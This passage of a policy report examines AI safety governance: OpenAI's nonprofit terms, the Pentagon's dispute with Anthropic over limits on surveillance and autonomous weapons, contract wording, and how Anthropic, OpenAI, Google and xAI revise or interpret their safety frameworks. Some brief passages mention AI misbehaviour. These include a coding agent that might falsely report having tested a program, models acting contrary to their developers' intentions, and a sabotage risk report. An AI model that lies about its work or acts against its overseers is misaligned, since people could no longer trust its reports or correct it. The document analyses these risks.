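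In October 2025, Jennings published the results in a statement of her terms, and Bonta published them in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. According to Jennings's statement, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

A safety committee at OpenAI's nonprofit can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. OpenAI must also give Delaware's Attorney General advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

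Outsiders can check whether OpenAI is keeping some of these terms. If the chair of the safety committee joined the company's board, anyone who had read the terms would know that OpenAI had broken them. Nobody outside the government and its participants could spot a similar breach of the federal framework.

The terms are less useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular model is safe. They settle who decides and what they may consider, but they do not give the public a report on each decision. If the committee approved a model after a close debate, outsiders might learn about the risk only from the summary that SB 53 requires.

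The attorneys general also had advantages that other negotiators lack. Their terms dealt mainly with corporate governance, so they could be published without revealing hacking tests or a list of companies holding unreleased models. Their bargaining power came from charity law, which let them challenge the restructuring if OpenAI refused their terms. Google and Meta are not controlled by charities, so the same approach would not work on them.

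## Who can waive an obligation: usage limits in Pentagon contracts

The attorneys general got their terms because OpenAI needed something from them. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the customer had the power, and it wanted two safety terms removed. The Pentagon first tried to negotiate, then threatened the company, and finally banned its products from military work. Two courts have since examined the dispute, so outsiders can follow this attempt to obtain a waiver in unusual detail.

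The case can show who decides what a contract term means, how one side can get rid of it, and what remedy the other side has, all of which also matter for a reporting clause. It can't show how often customers let developers off reporting, because both terms limited how the military could use Claude and neither required anyone to report anything. The incentives also differ, since under a reporting clause the developer owes the duty and the customer benefits from it.

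### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, most of it undisputed. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. That July it gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. Tillipman's Washington Technology article, *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling in 2025.

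Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce this policy on Claude Gov. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores either. It had to rely on the Pentagon and its contractors to respect the limits and to admit any breach.

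In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, that surveillance law predated what AI could do, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

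Anthropic may have been willing to make exceptions even to these two limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had described a procedure in December 2025 in which the Pentagon would call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Michael objected that this gave a supplier an approval role in military operations. The waiver would also have been private, since an Anthropic executive could have agreed in a phone call to permit a surveillance operation without the public ever knowing. Anthropic's version of the contract would therefore have protected Americans only from uses that Anthropic refused to approve.

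### The memo and the ultimatum

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add any-lawful-use language to every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Such a clause is a blanket waiver, so the Pentagon does not have to ask for an exception each time. The order applied to all vendors, including Google and xAI.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

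Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

Most customers who dislike a contract term can only take their own money elsewhere, but Hegseth also threatened Anthropic's sales to other customers. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Few suppliers could afford to risk losing that much to defend a safety term.

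Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different statutes, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
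|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

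In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. Her August ruling found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found that the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage, since it had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before declaring it a danger.

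The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result by two votes to one. The majority held that, under this statute, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, even if its intentions are good. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the California case concerned a different law. The surviving ban covers the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not the rest of the federal government.

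The courts described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin called the usage policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the appeals court's view that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both descriptions are partly right, because Anthropic cannot change a model that the military is already using but could train the next one to refuse more requests. The Pentagon tests each new model before deploying it, which should catch many such refusals but might miss one that appeared only in unusual conditions.

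The appeals court and Lin also gave different weight to a question that an Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's use in a military operation. The appeals court said the Pentagon had a reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed, citing a dispute over whether Anthropic's limits barred that use. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it imposed the ban, that Anthropic had no objection.

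The government's best argument does not depend on Anthropic having done anything wrong. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for punishing the vendor's other business, which Lin's ruling prevents.

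In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the majority's reasoning could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer for not paying, because that ability is also a power to "deny" the government its product.

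On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

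Neither case can restore the two limits. The suits are about the government's punishment of Anthropic, not about whether the Pentagon broke a contract, and Lin's March injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other AI providers. Even if Anthropic won both cases outright, the military could still buy a model without the limits.

### How the type of contract changes the remedy

A vendor's power to restrict government use depends heavily on how the government buys the product. An ordinary commercial purchase starts from the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy. The government can ask for broader rights, but the vendor must agree and may charge for them. Washington Technology therefore treats restrictions like Anthropic's as a normal result of buying commercial products rather than an unusual demand by an activist company.

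The 2025 prototype deals were other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon uses for research, prototypes and some production. They fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. The parties can set strict usage limits or none, and they have to write their own dispute procedure.

| | Ordinary procurement contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
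| Source of the terms | The federal rulebook, plus what the parties negotiate | What the parties negotiate |
| Government's power to end or change the deal | It can end the contract for its own convenience and direct changes | Depends on the agreement |
| Disputes | The Contract Disputes Act applies | The Act does not apply, though the parties can copy its procedures |
| Vendor's usual position in a dispute | Keep working, then claim money | Depends on the agreement |

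An ordinary contract thus gives the vendor a reliable but late remedy. An other transaction agreement could provide a better one, such as a right to suspend service during a dispute, but only if the vendor had enough bargaining power to get that term.

Ending the contract may not work either, especially when the military depends on the product. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

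Usage limits can also be harder to enforce when another company, the integrator, stands between the developer and the government. Claude reached classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a product of the defence contractor Palantir. In an arrangement like this, the integrator has separate agreements with the Pentagon and the developer, and their terms may not match. If the limits appear only in the integrator's agreement with the developer, the developer may have no claim against the military, and the integrator would have to confront its own customer to enforce them.

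A promise to report could fail at the same point. If a developer sent its test results only to the integrator, the government might never see them unless its own contract with the integrator required the integrator to pass them on.

### What OpenAI's wording leaves to the Pentagon

OpenAI said its Pentagon deal contained the same two protections Anthropic had wanted. The wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lets the military use the company's system "for all lawful purposes" and limits particular uses mostly by referring to existing law and policy.

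One clause in OpenAI's Pentagon contract bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it might be able to remove part of this limit without asking OpenAI. OpenAI says this cannot happen because the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". The published text cites a directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which gives that claim some support. But Washington Technology points out that OpenAI has not published the language that would show whether later changes to the rules apply.

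The original surveillance clause banned only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, and only as consistent with the laws it listed. After the public backlash, Altman posted new wording on X on 2 March, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", followed by a list that includes the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

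That opening phrase could mean that the ban is consistent with the law but applies independently of it, or that the ban goes only as far as the law does. The difference would matter if an agency bought phone location records and used the model to trace an American's movements. On the first reading, the contract forbids this even if the purchase was legal, while on the second, the agency can go ahead if government lawyers think it is legal.

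Tillipman prefers the second reading because the rest of the published agreement also relies on existing legal authorities. In practice, the Pentagon would apply whichever reading it preferred at the time, and OpenAI could dispute that reading afterwards.

The word "intentionally" creates another gap. An analyst might ask the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and receive a detailed profile of an American relative. The analyst did not intend to monitor an American, so the Pentagon could say it had kept its promise. Tillipman suggests closing this gap by defining surveillance to include foreseeable by-products, or by requiring a set procedure whenever they appear.

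Anthropic had raised unintended collection as one of the dangers in its own talks. OpenAI's wording appears to leave it out, so the two companies' surveillance limits differed.

One restriction in the amendments is clearer because it applies regardless of anyone's intentions. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. However, the parties could sign that agreement in private.

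| Limit | Who interprets it first | How it could be lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two prohibitions | The military user, unless the Pentagon asks Anthropic for an exception | Anthropic agrees to an exception or a new contract |
| OpenAI's autonomous weapons clause | The Pentagon | The Pentagon changes its policy, unless the contract fixes the 2023 version |
| OpenAI's surveillance clause | The Pentagon | The Pentagon reads the law or "intentionally" in its own favour, or both sides amend the clause |
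| OpenAI's bar on intelligence agencies | Both sides | Both sides sign a new agreement |
| Any vendor limit stricter than the law, under an any-lawful-use clause | The Pentagon decides what is lawful | The clause has already lifted it |

OpenAI's clauses still add a possible breach-of-contract claim to the law they mention. The company generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could argue that the same conduct broke its contract. It says it could then end the agreement.

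Similar wording would weaken a reporting clause. A promise to report incidents "consistent with applicable law" might require nothing once a legislature repealed the reporting law. A promise to report only incidents the company knows about would give it a reason not to investigate.

### Limits built into the software

The best reply to these doubts about wording is that OpenAI has other safeguards as well. Its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that the company operates and can update, and security-cleared OpenAI staff are involved in the deployment. OpenAI says this lets it check for itself whether the military is respecting its limits. The company argues in *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that this protects better than the approach of other labs that relied mainly on usage policies.

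That is plausible, because software can block a request before any harm occurs, while a breach-of-contract claim comes afterwards. Software also shifts the burden to the Pentagon. Anthropic would have had to discover a misuse of Claude Gov and complain about it, but if OpenAI's software blocks a request, the Pentagon has to ask OpenAI to let it through.

Whether OpenAI can refuse is less clear. The company claims "full discretion" over its safety software, but the contract permits use for all lawful purposes. The published text does not establish which provision takes precedence if the software blocks a lawful request. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models free from usage policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman thinks this instruction may cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. She also quotes Altman telling staff, "You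 do not get to make operational decisions."

The September ruling makes such safeguards riskier for a vendor. OpenAI can change its software while the military is using the model, which gives it more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, updating a filter during an operation probably does too. The Pentagon could then threaten to exclude the company when a request is blocked.

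With a technical control, the vendor can also waive the limit on its own. OpenAI could relax a filter for one customer without amending the contract or announcing the change. Technical controls are also much harder to apply to disclosure, because software that blocks answers cannot make a company publish a test result it wants to hide. The nearest equivalent would be to give the customer direct access to the tests or their records.

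### The draft clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) included a similar rule in the first draft of its clause for civilian agencies, which it revised in June, requiring vendors to allow any lawful government purpose. According to Tillipman, the draft would also have prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". That wording covers the model's behaviour as well as the contract, so a vendor could not accept the clause and keep the same limit in its software.

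A rule like this could spread quickly because many agencies buy software through GSA's master agreements and have little authority to change the terms. If a master agreement includes the vendor's usage policy, an individual agency generally cannot override it. Likewise, if GSA negotiated an any-lawful-use term into a master agreement, every agency ordering through it would presumably get a model without the vendor's extra limits, including agencies that had never objected to them.

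A vendor's usage limits can be a real problem for the government. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A public health agency may have good reasons to ask questions that a company would not want to answer for everyone. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to solve the problem with an exception for the CDC, which left the limits in place for other agencies. Nothing in the record before Lin indicated that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

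### Did publicity make up for the lack of a public process?

The dispute became unusually public for one about contract terms. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic. A boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, and OpenAI changed its contract within days. The litigation then revealed how the two sides had negotiated, including details of their private emails. Outsiders learned far more about these two limits than about the federal testing framework.

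A private contract term can attract public scrutiny, which can improve it. That happened here because Anthropic refused to give way and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media. Anthropic had already agreed in private talks to drop most of its other restrictions, and none of those concessions drew a comparable public argument. If a vendor accepts an any-lawful-use clause at the first request, reporters have no dispute to cover.

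Publicity may also have hurt Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government punished the company for airing the disagreement, and thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal with it after the punishment. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, finding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that the September decision could make other contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If so, outsiders would hear about fewer of the limits that vendors give up.

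## How companies rewrite and reinterpret their own safety policies

Anthropic could keep its limits on military use only if the Pentagon accepted them, but it can change its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, without a customer's agreement. The chief executive and a designated safety official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

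A company can weaken a safety promise by replacing it, by putting its legally required promises in a separate document and leaving the rest voluntary, or by interpreting the promise so narrowly that it does not apply. Leading developers faced criticism for each of these between August 2025 and February 2026.

### When Anthropic has to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, matched sets of safeguards to levels of capability. A model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon needed the ASL-3 safeguards. These had to resist persistent attempts at misuse and stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. Unless Anthropic could show that a model was well below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

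If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use faster interim measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it promised to withdraw the model from use, or to delete the weights if it could not secure them. It also promised to pause training any equally or more capable model until the required security was in place.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. GovAI notes that the original 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", so Anthropic had already widened the exception before 2026.

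In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay only for "highly capable" models. It defined these at the time as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Even for these models, the promise depends on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold | Act as though it has | Report the evidence and the remaining risk |
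| A released model lacks the safeguards it needs, and interim measures fail | Withdraw it and offer a less capable model | No specific promise to withdraw it |
| Anthropic cannot secure a model's weights, even temporarily | Delete them | No specific promise to delete them |
| A model in training matches one that needs stricter security | Pause until the security is in place | No specific promise to pause |
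| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | The general rules apply | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | The general rules apply | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A competitor with such a model has weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements if the danger is serious, but must admit the risk | No promise to delay |

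If Anthropic has no clear lead, one competitor without strong safeguards is enough to release it from its promise to delay. Suppose three rivals are close behind with highly capable models, and only two of them have strong safeguards. Anthropic then has no duty to delay. Even if each rival independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all three did would be only 51%.

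Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival's safeguards, which companies often keep secret. Uncertainty about a model led to stricter safeguards under version 2.2, whereas uncertainty about competitors removes the duty to delay under version 3.0.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promises to maintain ASL-3 or better for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. The main loss is in future protection, because security strong enough to stop hackers working for a hostile state is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even its remaining promises.

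### The case for the revision

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the old thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

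Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the federal government had made little progress on AI safety. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards alone. The research organisation RAND describes its top standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

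Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also thought rigid thresholds made honest assessment harder. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But under the old rules, being unable to tell whether a system had these capabilities had the same consequences as concluding that it did, so admitting uncertainty could force Anthropic to pause while its competitors kept building.

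Two weeks before it published version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

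That case is a better example of the ambiguity than of the pressure. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to have ASL-3 security and to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, but not necessarily to pause. Anthropic voluntarily published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. The pressure would have been greater at the next threshold, which required stronger security that Anthropic had not yet defined.

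Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, first reacted badly to version 3.0 but then became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the footnote to avoid it, or drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the third, which Anthropic chose. They think the second would have encouraged the company to understate how much risk its own models added, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

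They also say the revision lost the credible warning of serious risk that an actual pause would have given. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model would not get the same reaction. Anthropic could also have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability.

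Other critics objected to the broken promise itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz said the commitments Anthropic abandoned included one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. GovAI accepts that Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct them, even though the footnote had always made it conditional.

Honesty is a good defence of the revision, because a promise that a company does not expect to keep misleads anyone who relies on it. But the revision also weakens the case for using company policies instead of law. Anthropic dropped the promise because it didn't want to be bound while its competitors were free, and a statute can bind them all. Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers, possibly through national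 regulation.

### What Anthropic now promises to disclose

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy weakens the company's promises to act and, in exchange, gives the public more information. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its public models and any internal model that poses significant additional risks. In each report, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

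If a report by Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. GovAI says the contents of these reports appear broadly similar to what SB 53 requires companies to file confidentially with California. If so, Anthropic is voluntarily publishing some of the information that the state keeps confidential.

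Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it will grade its own progress. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments.

However, some earlier disclosure promises became weaker or disappeared:

- In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its basic safeguards. Version 3.0 has no such promise.
- Anthropic had also promised to publish information periodically about internal reports that it might have broken the policy. It now says only that it "may" tell the public about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

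An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a report meets both conditions, although the Trust can also find that the cuts were too heavy. The company says it is working towards wider outside review and had begun pilots before any model required such a review.

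### Changing a definition instead of a promise

A company can also change what a promise requires by redefining its terms. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the old deadline encouraged rushed tests. That may be a sensible reason, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the breach, but a company could not have extended a legal deadline on its own.

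Anthropic narrowed the security part of its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. Version 2.1 of its safety policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the company had to protect against. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that someone seeking help with a biological weapon was more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to steal the model. Outsiders would find it hard to rule out that the company changed the standard in order to meet it, although the timing does not prove this.

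After releasing version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Some changes added oversight. Version 3.2, from April, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to disclose in general terms when it has redacted a public report. The company says it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require a delay, but this leaves the decision with Anthropic.

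Version 3.4 also reduced an internal check. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see the unredacted reports so that they could object if the public version left out too much. Now only 200 employees have to see them, and the others get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

The definition of a highly capable model matters most, because it determines when Anthropic must delay and when it may need an outside review. Under version 3.4, a model can meet the definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It can also meet the definition if AI progress as a whole accelerates dramatically, to roughly double its previous rate, and automation is a likely cause.

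Anthropic measures progress as an "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If the normal scaleup is 9-fold a year, doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, which is an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9).

Suppose progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI researchers, but their help keeps it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because two years of 3-fold growth (3 × 3 = 9) now happen in one. But overall growth is still the usual 9-fold, so this part of the threshold is not met. Anthropic confirmed this reading in version 3.4, arguing that the threshold should catch runaway acceleration and that a steady trend might continue. The choice is defensible, but it means AI could do much of the research without triggering a delay or an outside review.

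### A binding document and a voluntary one

SB 53 was supposed to make it harder for companies to drop their safety promises. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it said developers would have to be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". It also cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the bill would formalise. A reader could easily have concluded that the penalties would apply to that policy.

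On 19 December, Anthropic instead published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The company was the first major AI developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said the new document would serve as its framework under SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

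| Promise or duty | Source | Can California enforce it under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's stated approach to catastrophic risk | Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes |
| Summarise risk assessments when releasing a new model | SB 53 | Yes |
| Delay a highly capable model in certain situations | Responsible Scaling Policy | Only if the compliance framework repeats the promise |
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Responsible Scaling Policy | Only if the compliance framework repeats the promise |
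| Get an outside review of some Risk Reports | Responsible Scaling Policy | Only if the compliance framework repeats the promise |
| Achieve the company's safety goals | Frontier Safety Roadmap | No, because Anthropic presents them as goals |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, including in voluntary reports | SB 53 | Yes, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith |

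This table follows Anthropic's own division of the documents. California's Attorney General could argue that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework under the law, since it describes how the company manages catastrophic risk.

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and possible violations of them. Gallagher charges that Anthropic's compliance framework is much thinner than its voluntary policy and defines levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards at each level. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the framework, because it was easy to comply with.

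Anthropic says the two documents serve different purposes. The voluntary policy describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law, and concentrates on the worst risks. In that policy, Anthropic also defines "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than SB 53 does, to mean threats such as human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems.

Separating the compliance framework from the voluntary policy has one clear benefit, which is that SB 53 kept some risks in a public document after Anthropic had narrowed its own list. The framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which the company left out of the risk thresholds in version 3.0 of its policy.

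But the separation also limits what the law protects. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 ensured companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary policy. It did so openly and explained the change in detail, but SB 53 did not require an explanation because Anthropic had separated the documents. Another company could make the same kind of change with much less explanation.

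### Who decides what a policy means?

Companies usually interpret their own safety policies. Anthropic said in version 2.2 of its safety policy that its chief executive or designated safety official would resolve unintentional ambiguities. A customer can take a dispute over an ambiguous contract to court, where judges often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it. People outside a company usually cannot challenge its interpretation of a voluntary policy in this way.

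Gallagher describes three disputes in which the company's own interpretation of its safety policy allowed a release. The Midas Project criticizes these companies, so its account is evidence of the disagreement, not a neutral ruling.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company had classified as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged later in the report that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

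OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and the AI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was clear.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguard may never apply, because it depends on long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to measure. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic handled this kind of uncertainty by treating a model as dangerous until tests showed otherwise, which also made the policy's thresholds so burdensome.

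Google's case concerned whether an update was large enough to need new safety tests. The company's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

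When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied. After a second question, Google added that it had run more evaluations and that these had found Deep Think safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it, a document describing the model and its safety tests. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

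That suspicion is plausible but unproven, since giving a model more computing power for each question can also raise its score. A reasoning score is also weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. But Google's own rule depends on performance, not on whether the underlying model is new, so the company's first answer did not settle the question. Its second answer may mean that it kept its promise to run tests, but outsiders could not check this without published results.

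xAI had a numerical limit, which should have been easier to apply. Its August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company answered that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

The Midas Project argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding agent because it can act as well as answer questions. A coding agent might, for example, falsely report that it had tested a program before installing it. This is a good reason to apply the limit to coding models, though a conversational test might not predict how often a model lies about code. xAI could have exempted coding models in its framework and explained why before the release. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit.

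The precise limit made xAI's departure from its rule easier to spot than the alleged departures at OpenAI and Google. But the limit did not stop the release, because xAI could still decide which models it covered.

Gallagher suggests borrowing from financial accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent body supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to American public companies. A similar body for AI could have told OpenAI before the release whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the extra safeguards, and could have rewritten the rule for every developer if the wording really was unclear.

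## Are the promises kept? What the studies measured

Disputes over individual releases cannot show how often companies keep their safety promises, because critics pick the cases that look bad. Several research teams have instead scored many companies against the same criteria. Only one of these studies was designed to check whether companies had kept a pledge, and all of them rely heavily on documents the companies chose to release.

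### Scoring the White House pledge

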